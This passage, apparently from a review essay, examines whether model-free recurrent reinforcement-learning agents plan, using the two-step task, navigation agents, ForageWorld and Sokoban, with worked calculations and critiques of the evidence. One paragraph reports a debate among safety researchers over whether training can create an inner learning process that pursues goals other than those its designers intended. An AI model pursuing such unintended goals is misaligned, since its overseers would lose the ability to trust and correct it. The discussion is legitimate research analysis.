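Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) make that objection precise in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a policy as a program with limited running time, and prove that there are tasks on which programs with more time do arbitrarily better than any program with less. The proof adapts a classic computer science theorem that more running time lets a computer solve more problems. The advantage doesn't depend on earlier training or a variety of tasks. They also prove that a policy with too little time can match the best policy on every training task and still fail on longer ones.

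Ghugare and colleagues ran experiments on 31 tasks with a network that applies the same small recurrent block several times before each decision. More repetitions generally improved performance. On tasks that took more steps than those in training, the network outperformed ordinary deep networks with up to five times as many parameters. However, the block's state starts from zero at every decision, so the benefit came from more time to compute and not from memory of earlier steps. The theorem shows that some tasks reward extra computation, but not that the computation has to consist of imagining future actions and comparing their results.

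## Does a recurrent agent's behaviour in the two-step task show that it uses a model?

Many neuroscientists use a gambling game called the *two-step task* to distinguish planning from habit in people and rodents. In 2016, a recurrent network with model-free training produced the pattern of choices that they usually attribute to planning. But the task is designed to detect a simple kind of habit, and an agent with memory can form more complex habits that the task may miss.

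### The task and the test

The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the task in 2011. On each trial the player chooses between two actions. Each action usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other. The place then pays a reward or doesn't, and the chance of a reward there changes from time to time. (In the original version the player also makes a second choice on arrival.)

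The informative trials are those in which the player's action leads to the less likely place and the player finds a reward there. A simple model-free learner credits the action it took and becomes more likely to repeat it. A player who knows where the actions usually lead would switch, because the other action is more likely to lead back to the rewarded place.

Researchers measure this with the *stay probability*, the fraction of trials on which the player repeats its first choice from the previous trial. They calculate it separately for common and rare transitions, with and without a reward. The standard interpretation is that the player is model-free if a reward makes it stay after either kind of transition, and model-based if a reward makes it stay after a common transition but switch after a rare one.

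Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, used advantage actor-critic (A2C) to train a 48-unit LSTM on a version of this task. From the starting state $S_1$, action $a_1$ led to $S_2$ with probability 0.75 and to $S_3$ with probability 0.25, and $a_2$ reversed these probabilities. One of the two second-stage states, chosen at random at the start of each ten-trial episode, gave a reward with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The transition probabilities never changed.

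The network's inputs included the current state, its previous action and the previous reward. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so only the recurrent state could change with experience. The stay probabilities had the full model-based pattern. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs.

This control shows that the network used rewards from earlier in the episode, because nothing else in its inputs could indicate which state was better. It also had to remember which state the reward had come from, since it was back in $S_1$ by the next choice. The experiment is therefore good evidence of memory, but the control does not test whether the network looked ahead.

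### One trial, step by step

Suppose that on the first trial the agent takes $a_1$, lands in $S_3$ by the rare transition and receives a reward. (The paper at one point gives $a_2$ leading to $S_3$ as its example of a rare transition, but under its own probabilities that is the common one.) Before the trial, the chance that $S_3$ is the better state was 0.5. Bayes' rule now gives

$$p = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

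The expected reward in $S_3$ is therefore $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and in $S_2$ it is 0.18. A planner weights these by the transition probabilities:

$$a_1: \; 0.75 \times 0.18 + 0.25 \times 0.82 = 0.34$$
$$a_2: \; 0.25 \times 0.18 + 0.75 \times 0.82 = 0.66$$

It should switch to $a_2$. A simple model-free learner that starts with both actions at 0.5 would raise its value for $a_1$, leave $a_2$ alone and repeat $a_1$. The same arithmetic covers the other three outcomes of a first trial with $a_1$:

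| Place reached | Reward | Chance that $S_3$ is better | Value of $a_1$ | Value of $a_2$ | Planner | Simple model-free learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S_2$ (common) | yes | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | stays | stays |
| $S_2$ (common) | no | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.66 | switches | switches |
| $S_3$ (rare) | yes | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.66 | switches | stays |
| $S_3$ (rare) | no | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | stays | switches |

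The two agents disagree only after rare transitions, so those trials carry the whole weight of the test.

### A remembered bit and a fixed habit

But a third kind of agent makes the same choices as the planner in every row of the table without ever considering where an action might lead. It keeps one bit, which indicates the state it currently takes to be better. After a reward it stores the state it is in, and after a missing reward it stores the other state. Back in $S_1$, it follows a fixed rule of taking $a_1$ if the bit indicates $S_2$ and $a_2$ if it indicates $S_3$.

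*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) described this possibility before Wang and colleagues ran their experiment. Its "reward-as-cue" agent treats the previous trial's place and outcome as a cue, and learns by ordinary model-free methods which action to take after each of the four possible combinations. A more capable "latent-state" agent continually updates the probability that one place is better than the other, and uses a fixed rule to choose an action based on that probability.

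In Wang and colleagues' task, the running probability is easy to keep. Every reward in $S_3$ and every missing reward in $S_2$ favours $S_3$ by odds of 9 to 1, and the other two outcomes favour $S_2$ by as much. An agent can simply count the evidence for $S_3$ and subtract the evidence for $S_2$. If $p$ is the resulting probability that $S_3$ is better, the planner's calculation for any trial comes down to

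$$\text{value of } a_2 - \text{value of } a_1 = 0.4\,(2p - 1)$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. A planner that always takes the better action therefore chooses $a_2$ exactly when the count favours $S_3$, and so does an agent with the fixed rule. Apart from ties, the two make the same choice on every trial, so no analysis of their choices could distinguish them.

Model-free training could easily produce the fixed rule. In episodes where $S_3$ is better, $a_2$ leads to more reward on average, so the actor's updates strengthen the link between "$S_3$ is good" in memory and $a_2$, just as they link the road sign to a turn in the corridor task. The transition probabilities affect how much more reward $a_2$ leads to, but the network doesn't have to represent them. It only needs to learn which action goes with which state, and the weights can store this because it is the same in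 every episode.

Simulations by Akam and colleagues show how well such habits can do. In their simplified version of the task, common transitions had a probability of 0.8, and the better place changed every 50 trials. A planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%. The latent-state agent's score did not differ significantly from the planner's. A high score is therefore no better evidence of planning than the stay pattern is.

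They also found a flaw in the stay-probability test that is unrelated to memory. In the simplified task, even the simple model-free learner seemed to take the transitions into account, although it was built to ignore them. This happened because an agent tends to choose correctly when it already strongly prefers the right action. With their probabilities, a correct choice leads to a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one 80% of the time, and a wrong choice does so only 20% of the time. Those outcomes therefore tend to follow strong preferences, and an agent with a strong preference is likely to stay anyway. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices to the statistical analysis removed the false signal. This correction can't remove the other problem, because an agent with a remembered bit does respond to the combination of place and reward.

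Wang and colleagues acknowledged the objection in their conclusion. They described the explanation that involves no look-ahead and wrote, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

### Longer episodes and prediction errors

Most of the same team returned to the task in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex much as A2C trains a recurrent network. Episodes now lasted 100 trials, common transitions had a probability of 0.8, and the better state had a 2.5% chance of changing at the start of each trial. The researchers trained eight networks from different random starting points, and all eight showed the model-based pattern.

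Two further analyses seemed to strengthen the case. One measured how the outcomes of the last five trials affected the next choice. An agent that uses only the latest reward as its cue would show no effect of earlier trials, but the networks did. This counts against the one-bit habit in its simplest form, but not against the latent-state agent, which also accumulates evidence over several trials. Since the better state can change, that agent should discount old evidence a little on each trial. If it is 90% sure of $S_3$ after one trial, it should be 88% sure at the start of the next. The influence of past trials on its choices therefore fades gradually, as it does for a planner.

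In the other analysis, Wang and colleagues compared the critic's prediction errors in one trained network with those of a planner and a standard model-free learner. A prediction error is the difference between the reward predicted and what followed. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors. The part of the model-free learner's errors that was uncorrelated with the planner's accounted for almost none of it.

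That is a close match, but the planner in this comparison also kept a running probability, $p$, of which state was better, and updated it with full knowledge of the task. With fixed transitions, the expected reward at each stage depends only on $p$. The expected reward from $a_2$, for example, is $0.26 + 0.48p$. A critic can learn this linear relationship from experience, without working out where $a_2$ leads and how much reward each state gives. A latent-state agent with a well-trained critic would therefore have the same prediction errors as the planner. So the analysis rules out a learner that only credits its last action, but not the latent-state agent, which is the main alternative to planning.

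### What a trained network carries from trial to trial

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, compared these explanations more directly. They trained a recurrent agent to earn rewards in a two-step task and studied how each trial changed its preferences. They expressed the preference as

$$L = \log \frac{P(a_1)}{P(a_2)}$$

which is zero when the agent is indifferent. For each combination of action, place and reward, they plotted the change in $L$ against its current value.

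Such plots can distinguish agents whose choices look alike in a table of stay probabilities. A Bayesian observer of two options, one good and one bad, treats a missing reward from one as equivalent to a reward from the other. It also updates its beliefs only a little when it is already confident, whereas an agent that learns values from prediction errors makes a large update after a surprising outcome because the prediction error is large.

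The trained agent's plot resembled that of a Bayesian observer that carried a single number from trial to trial, not that of either model-based learner that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to the agent's choices. The match was imperfect, because the same event could change $L$ by slightly different amounts from the same preference, depending on what had happened earlier. The network's state therefore contained traces of its history that an ideal observer would have discarded.

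This is the best evidence here about what such networks learn, and it favours the latent-state explanation that Akam and colleagues proposed ten years earlier. It doesn't strictly rule out look-ahead, because the model-based learners in the comparison differ from the Bayesian observer in how they learn the value of each place as well as in how they use it. A planner could start from the observer's single number, multiply out the transition probabilities before each choice and reach the same preferences. But the fixed rule is a simpler explanation of the same behaviour, and the extra computation would earn no more reward in this task.

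Training on reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will represent beliefs clearly. Ji-An and colleagues found that before training had converged, their agent's internal representations were unlike those of any standard model of learning. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compared recurrent agents trained on reward alone with agents that also had modules for making predictions, and reported that these modules improved the representation of beliefs.

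### Has the network learned a learning algorithm?

Wang and colleagues argued more broadly that in meta-reinforcement learning, where a network adapts within an episode while its weights stay fixed, the recurrent state runs a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, separate from the A2C that trained the weights. This claim doesn't depend on the two-step task.

Their best examples come from bandit tasks. In one, Wang and colleagues gave the agent eleven levers and five pulls. Nine levers gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the amount indicated which lever gave 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh lever first, although an ordinary lever would have given more on average, and then pulled the best lever every time. In another task, from the 2018 paper, the reward probabilities were stable in some periods and changed quickly in others. The network adapted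 faster when they were changing, and its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that A2C used to adjust its weights.

AI safety researchers later disagreed about how important this was. Some saw it as evidence that training can spontaneously create a learning process inside a network, with its own way of exploring and improving. That would matter for safety because such a process might optimize for something other than what the designers trained the network to do.

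Others replied that the result follows from basic theory. When an agent can't see which lever is best, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, and the previous reward is one more observation. Any successful agent will therefore try different options and then favour those that worked. On this view, "the network learned a learning algorithm" means only that its policy depends on its history. A simple rule, such as usually choosing the option that has recently given the most reward, could produce much of the behaviour without any internal search. Defenders of the stronger reading answer that the networks do more than follow such a rule, citing evidence that the recurrent state holds the quantities that an ideal Bayesian learner would need.

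An agent that counts evidence in the two-step task is following a policy that depends on history, and it is also running a learning algorithm, since it uses its experience to do better. One of the sharpest critics accepted either description as reasonable. The critics are right that we can infer little about the mechanism from better performance with fixed weights. The theory describes what a successful agent has to do but doesn't guarantee that A2C will learn to do it, so Wang and colleagues' results add evidence that it can.

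The dispute has limited bearing on planning, because an algorithm that adds and subtracts evidence contains no candidate actions and no predictions of their results. Even the agent that sacrifices reward to pull the eleventh lever could be following a rule to pull that lever first and then the one it indicates. Training would reinforce this rule even if the agent didn't foresee the benefit, because episodes that begin that way earn more in total.

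### What changing the transitions can add

Akam and colleagues suggested a way to make the remembered bit insufficient: let the transitions reverse from time to time, so that $a_1$ sometimes leads mainly to $S_2$ and sometimes mainly to $S_3$. Knowing that $S_3$ is good no longer settles which action to take. If $q$ is the probability that the transitions are in their usual arrangement, and the agent's uncertainty about $q$ is independent of its uncertainty about $p$, the planner's comparison becomes

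$$\text{value of } a_2 - \text{value of } a_1 = 0.4\,(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

The agent now has to combine two facts, and either one can reverse the meaning of the other.

In this version of the task, the agent takes $a_1$, reaches $S_3$ and receives a reward, as in the earlier trial, but it begins with no idea which arrangement is in force. Reaching $S_3$ is evidence that the transitions have reversed, and $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The value of $a_1$ is then 0.58 and that of $a_2$ is 0.42, so a planner should now repeat $a_1$, as a simple model-free learner would. The usual test would count this choice as model-free. Researchers who let the transitions change therefore have to account for what the agent could have known about them at the time. In the simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner that revised its estimates of the transitions quickly also lost much of the standard model-based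 pattern.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained recurrent networks on a task with such reversals. They wanted to explain why people seem to have both a deliberate and a habitual way of choosing. Their agent had two recurrent networks, a control policy $\pi$ that chose the actions and a default policy $\pi_0$ that learned a simpler version of the same behaviour. Training maximized

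$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[\,L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\,]$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $L(\pi_0)$ measures the complexity of the default policy, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the two penalties. With some settings, the control policy showed the model-based pattern and the default policy the model-free one. When the researchers disabled the control network, the agent's behaviour moved away from the model-based pattern.

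This goes further than the experiments with fixed transitions, since a fixed link between place and action can't produce the right choices here. But it is weak evidence that model-free training leads to planning, for three reasons. The two penalties, as well as reward, shaped what the agent learned. The clean division between the networks appeared only for what Moskovitz and colleagues call "carefully-chosen parameterizations", and mixed patterns were common elsewhere. The task also gave the agent an explicit cue when the transitions reversed, so it didn't have to learn the new transitions from experience.

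Even without the cue, there would be only four situations to learn:

| Better state | Transitions | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| $S_2$ | usual | $a_1$ |
| $S_2$ | reversed | $a_2$ |
| $S_3$ | usual | $a_2$ |
| $S_3$ | reversed | $a_1$ |

A network that encounters all four cases often enough in training can memorise this table. It would have to track two facts instead of one and combine them nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks can do that. Reversals make the habit harder to learn, but not impossible.

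Moskovitz and colleagues also write that recurrent networks can develop "genuinely model-based computations" under comparable conditions. They support this with the 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues, in which the transitions never changed and a fixed habit could have produced the same choices. The two-step results are therefore good evidence that model-free training can produce useful beliefs in an agent's recurrent state, but very little evidence that the agent uses those beliefs to look ahead. Testing for this would require situations that the agent couldn't have learned by rote, for instance ones where the rewards or transitions change in new ways after training.

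## Do recurrent agents remember places and use the memory to choose routes?

In the two-step task, an agent could choose well by keeping and updating one number. Navigating unfamiliar places requires remembering more. If every episode takes place in a new building or landscape, an agent can't learn the right moves in advance and has to learn the layout as it explores. Several studies have found that recurrent agents remember places in such tasks. It is harder to show that they plan routes, because an agent can go straight back to a remembered place without considering other routes.

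*When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026), a study of navigation in changing environments, contrasts remembering a path with remembering a map. A remembered path is like a model-free policy and is useful for one goal. A map lets an agent plan from any starting point to any goal. An agent could also store just the direction and distance to a place, which is less information than a path or a map.

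Suppose an agent remembers food 20 cells to the east, beyond a lake that it has already walked around. An agent that stores only the food's direction and distance heads east until it meets the water and then follows the shore, whereas one that plans over a map sets off around the lake from the start. On open ground, both walk straight to the food, so an observer can't tell them apart.

### A hidden platform

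Neuroscientists often test the spatial memory of rodents in the Morris water maze, a tank in which the animal has to find a platform it can't see. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) trained agents on a simplified simulation of the maze. The agent moves around a circular space by controlling its acceleration, and detects the platform only when on top of it. Once the agent has spent five steps on the platform, the program moves it to a random position. The platform stays in the same place for the whole 200-step episode, then gets a new position for the next one.

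Their main method, the recurrent deterministic policy gradient, is a form of actor-critic training for continuous actions. The actor $\mu$ outputs one action instead of a set of probabilities, and the critic estimates the value $Q$ of that action given the history $h_t$. Training changes the actor's weights in the direction

$$\frac{\partial Q(h_t,a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\mu(h_t)}\;\frac{\partial \mu(h_t)}{\partial \theta}$$

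which nudges each action towards one that the critic rates more highly. The errors flow back through the whole episode.

The recurrent agents reached the platform much more quickly on their second and third attempts than on their first. A feedforward agent learned a limited search strategy but didn't use its earlier success to find the platform again. Model-free training had therefore produced a memory for a place. But the tank has no obstacles, so an agent that has stored the platform's position $m$ and knows its own position $p_t$ can find the way by computing $m - p_t$, without comparing routes.

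*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) examines how a network keeps track of its own position. The agents run along a track at varying speeds and earn a reward for stopping in a zone in the middle. On half the trials nothing marks the zone, so the agents have to estimate their own position by adding up their movements (path integration). They still stopped in the right place when Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds, so the agents were tracking distance, not time.

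Most of the information about location lay in two dimensions of the network's activity. When the researchers held those dimensions at values that normally meant "far from the zone", the agent didn't stop anywhere on the track, and when they used values for the zone itself or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. An agent held at the "far from the zone" values ran past the zone even when it was visibly marked.

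This is direct evidence that a recurrent state can represent a place and control behaviour. But the behaviour needs only a fixed rule, because the zone was in the same position in every episode. The weights could store where to stop, while the recurrent state supplied the current location. Hawes and Nolan also trained agents in a two-dimensional maze with five possible reward zones, but there too the zones were familiar, and a cue specified the right one.

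### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent has more reason to remember a layout when it hasn't met the obstacles before. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained LSTM agents to walk to given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch, and received only the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, and their previous action. An agent could locate a wall only by walking into it and detecting that its own position hadn't changed.

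The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, while agents without memory almost always failed. Wijmans and colleagues also limited the trained agents to their last $k$ observations, and performance improved as $k$ increased to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking. The agents therefore used information from much further back than their last collision.

The agents' paths were not very efficient. The length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the agent's path averaged 62.9%, with failures counted as zero. The agents mostly followed walls and often went down dead ends.

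To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent of the same design to navigate with the first agent's final recurrent state copied into it. The second agent began at the original starting point and had the same goal. Its efficiency was 85.0%, about the same as the best agents with cameras. It did equally well when it had to go from the goal back to the start.

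The memory accounts for only about 13 of the 22 points of improvement. That is how much lower a second agent scored when it began with an empty memory instead of the transplant. About 3 more points came from the second agents skipping the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed, which had lowered the first agent's average. When the researchers moved an untrained LSTM along the same path and transplanted its memory, the second agent did no better than with an empty memory, so the 13 points came from something the first agent had learned to record.

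The second agent saved distance mainly by leaving out the first agent's detours. It could do this without comparing routes, because the first agent's memory had largely dropped them. Decoders recovered the first agent's earlier positions less accurately for those stretches. The second agent also cut through places the first had never visited. On episodes where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the old path, or 0.55 metres on the return journey. A forward step is 0.25 metres, so much of this gap could come from cutting corners on the old path.

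Another network could reconstruct a rough floor plan from the trained agent's memory. The predicted and true open space overlapped by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% from an untrained agent's memory. Results were mixed for agents with a depth camera, because the floor plan was easier to recover from a trained agent's memory by one measure and from an untrained agent's by another. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution.

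They define a map as a representation of space that supports abilities such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that this is weaker than one well-known definition of a "cognitive map", which requires an agent to be able to reach any goal from any starting point without being told where it is starting. The transplant shows that the memory contains information useful for choosing a shorter route, but not how the second agent chose its route. Training rewarded that agent at every step for reducing its true walking distance to the goal, so it could have learned to turn the memory's contents directly into good moves.

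### ForageWorld

In the blind-navigation task, the agent is told where to go. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a task called ForageWorld, in which the agent also has to decide which remembered place to visit. The arena is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, about 1% of the arena. It gets food from cows, which live in patches that run out as it eats and refill slowly. Lakes provide unlimited water. Predators chase the agent when they see it, and it sometimes has to sleep, when it can't move. When the agent dies, it restarts in a new, randomly generated arena.

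The reward at each step depends on four levels, each of which should stay above 5:

$$r_t = 0.1\,\big[1 + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{health}-5) + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{food}-5) + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{drink}-5) + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{energy}-5)\big]$$

The agent earns 0.5 per step when all four levels are high and loses 0.3 when all are low. (The paper describes the reward as positive only when every level is high, but by its formula an agent with one low level still earns 0.3.) The agent gets no reward for exploring or for remembering where food is.

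The agent was a GRU with 512 units and about 6.5 million parameters in total, trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. In a new arena, trained agents first made loops out from the starting point and back. These loops grew larger and turned to cover new directions. Later, the agents mostly moved directly between food patches they had already found, though they still explored some of the time. They ate about once every 95 steps.

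Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared this agent with two others, using five training runs of each. A feedforward network, which has no memory, did substantially worse. It often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. A recurrent network with 64 units and about 550,000 parameters also did substantially worse.

Memory clearly helps in ForageWorld, but the comparison with the feedforward network doesn't show what the agent needs to remember. An agent could escape from a small loop by remembering its last few moves, without remembering distant food. The result for the 64-unit network is even less specific, because a smaller network has less capacity for everything, including recognising predators and choosing actions.

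### Which patches the agents returned to

To test whether the agents used past experience to choose between patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 revisiting decisions by five agents. The regression predicts whether an agent will choose a patch from features of what happened there earlier in the episode. A positive coefficient means the agents favoured patches with more of that feature, and a negative coefficient means they avoided them.

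| Feature of the patch | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | < 0.001 |
| Number of cows seen | 0.531 | < 0.001 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position there | 0.095 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.093 | < 0.001 |
| Rate of eating | −0.080 | 0.008 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.032 |
| Rate of drinking | 0.007 | 0.809 |

The agent prefers patches it visited recently and patches where it saw many cows. These two large effects make sense if it remembers patches. The other effects are small. The paper describes one of them, time spent at the patch, as a mild preference, although its coefficient is negative.

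The regression leaves out distance, which is an important omission because patches that the agent visited recently are often close by. An agent that always went to the nearest patch could therefore also appear to prefer recent ones. The method for identifying decisions has a related problem. The researchers looked for occasions when an agent ate at a patch and placed the decision 50 steps earlier, so they would also count decisions for an agent that wandered about and ate whatever it came across. Such an agent would be more likely to come across a nearby patch or one with many cows.

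The features also predict the choices only weakly. The regression's reported likelihood implies that it gave the actual choices an average probability of about 53% (geometric mean), compared with 50% for chance. The agents may well have remembered the quality of each patch, but the regression is modest evidence that they did, and it provides no evidence about how they found their way to the patches.

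### Reading past and future positions

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's past and future positions from its recurrent state at a single moment. They fitted it to the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. The decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50–100 steps in the past or future, and one decoder worked for the same agent across many arenas.

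But reward was not the agent's only teacher. The network had an extra output for its position relative to the starting point, and training penalised the squared error of this estimate:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat p_t$ is the network's estimate. The extra output used the same recurrent state as the actor and the critic, so this training pushed that state to encode position whether or not position helped the agent survive. The objective doesn't include predicting the future, and the agent remains model-free in the usual sense. But to track its position, a network has to learn how far and in which direction each move takes it, which is part of what a world model contains.

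When the researchers removed this objective, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions. Performance also dropped in large arenas but not in small ones. The agents' movement patterns hardly changed, so the behaviour that looks most like planning, including the shift from exploratory loops to direct revisits, doesn't seem to depend on the position code that the decoder read. Agents without the objective may have represented places in a form that a linear decoder can't read, or relied on something simpler.

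Even with the objective, an accurate forecast of the agent's future position doesn't show that the agent has a plan. The agent starts in the centre, 48 cells from each edge. If it is now 40 cells east of the centre, it can go at most 8 cells further east, so 50 steps later it will probably be west of its current position. A decoder given only the current position can use this, along with habits such as the agent's tendency to return to its starting point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared their decoder with a guess based on the agent's average displacement, which ignores where the agent is. A decoder given the agent's current position and direction of movement would have been a more informative comparison, because only an advantage over that decoder would suggest that the recurrent state contains something more specific about where the agent is going.

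The blind agents gave a different result. Wijmans and colleagues could decode where an agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres by chance. They could also predict its position 10 steps ahead, but their long-range predictions were no better than chance. The largest prediction errors came when the agent was about to turn back. They point out that an agent aiming to arrive quickly wouldn't have taken a path if it had predicted having to turn back.

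### The case for "implicit planning"

In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) explain why they describe the ForageWorld agents as planning implicitly. The agents weigh several features of a patch's history when choosing where to go, but they are trained without a planning objective and have no separate model that predicts the future. Most importantly, the agents' future positions can be read from the recurrent state, which the researchers call "a strong indicator of planning". They also suggest that planning may be a matter of degree and can occur alongside other computations in the same network.

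The researchers acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent moving towards food is planning its route, deciding from moment to moment on the basis of memory, or following a simple heuristic. The argument therefore depends mostly on the decoding, which has the weaknesses described above. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans. A decoded future position could be part of a plan, but ForageWorld provides no evidence that the agents considered an alternative route and rejected it, and the researchers didn't alter the decoded positions to see whether the agents would change course.

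The arena contains obstacles, so an agent's path could help show what it remembers. If it turned early to avoid a lake it remembered but couldn't yet see, the turn would be hard to explain by a stored direction and distance. But the researchers couldn't log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, so such cases are difficult to find in their data.

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a GRU agent that was trained with PPO and controlled a real robot. They found that its memory held information about the structure of the scene and evidence of fairly precise plans over a limited horizon. This agent, too, had an additional training objective, estimating the goal's position relative to itself. Both studies that report readable future paths over more than a few steps therefore trained the agent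 explicitly on spatial information. The blind agents, which were trained on reward alone, had memories that held information mainly about the past.

Some engineers design an agent's memory as a map instead of relying on an ordinary recurrent network to develop one. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) gives a legged robot a recurrent memory laid out to match the geometry of its surroundings. The contents of this memory go directly into the network that controls the legs, whereas a conventional system would use a planner to examine the map and pick the next place to explore. The robot learns where to go next together with how to walk. An agent can therefore have a map and still choose its movements without a separate planning step, so finding a map in an agent's memory doesn't show how the agent uses it.

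## Do recurrent agents that see the whole puzzle behave as if they plan?

In the navigation tasks, agents needed memory just to know where things were, so the benefit of recurrent state was only weak evidence of planning. The puzzle Sokoban avoids this problem because the whole board is visible. If recurrent state still improves an agent's play, it most likely does so by carrying unfinished computation from one step to the next.

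### A puzzle in full view

The usual version of Sokoban has four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid with walls. When the player walks into a box, the box moves one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner isn't a target. The agent gets no specific penalty for making a level unsolvable. It earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for each step.

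Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, as Bush and colleagues note, which means that no known method solves every large puzzle quickly. A program generates the levels at random, and researchers test agents on levels they weren't trained on, so memorised solutions are of little use.

Memory still has two small uses. An agent can use it to track how many steps are left before the time limit, which the board doesn't show, and to avoid walking in circles by remembering its recent moves.

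### A memory in the shape of the board

Guez and colleagues built the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) from convolutional LSTM layers. These have the same gates as an ordinary LSTM, but their memory cells form a grid that matches the board, with 32 cells for each square. Each update to a square's cells depends on the activity at that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights used for every square.

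DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. If $i_t$ is the encoded image of the board and $s_t$ is the content of all the layers, then

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f_\theta(s_{t,n-1},\, i_t) \;\text{ for } n = 1,\dots,N, \qquad s_t = s_{t,N}$$

Every repeat uses the same weights $\theta$, so a larger N adds computation but no weights. Each step starts from the state where the last one ended, so a calculation can continue from move to move.

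Because the connections are local, some calculations take several updates. Each layer can move information one square per update, so in DRC(3,3) information can travel about nine squares before each move. The median solution to a training level is 30 moves long. A shortcut sends every square a summary of activity across the board, but the summary leaves out most of the information about where things are.

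Guez and colleagues trained the network with an ordinary actor-critic method, using a discount factor of 0.97 and backpropagating errors through 20 steps. They never trained it to predict the next board.

### Three behavioural tests

Guez and colleagues tested for the three properties they expect of a planner: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time.

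For the first test, they trained agents on levels with four boxes and then tested them on levels with more boxes. With seven boxes, the success rate fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and makes one update per step. For the second test, they trained both networks on only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse.

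DRC(3,3)'s results are impressive, but they come from comparing two recurrent networks, one of which has about 300,000 more weights and does three times as much computation, so they don't isolate the effect of carrying state from one move to the next. DRC(3,3) also did better on new levels when Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to imitate an expert, so its advantage isn't specific to learning from reward. In that experiment, both networks made similar numbers of errors on small training sets.

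In the third and more informative test, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept receiving the same image and updating its state. Five trained DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, solved about 5% more of them with this extra time.

The idle steps don't change the weights or the board, and they give the agent no new information. If the network cleared its state before every move, they would make no difference. The gain therefore shows that the state carries the results of useful computation from one step to the next. A record of recent moves can't explain the gain, because the agent hasn't made any moves.

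The gain from extra time depends on the choice of levels. To create the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they erased at every step. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels, and they kept new levels that it failed ten times. The medium set therefore consists of levels that are hard for a small network that carries no state between steps. On ordinary levels, extra time could add very little because DRC(3,3) already solved 99% of them.

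Recurrence alone didn't produce the effect. A flat LSTM, whose memory has no spatial layout, gained nothing from idle steps. But flat LSTMs played Sokoban poorly (the larger of two versions solved 74% of ordinary levels), so this one may have had no useful calculation to continue during those steps.

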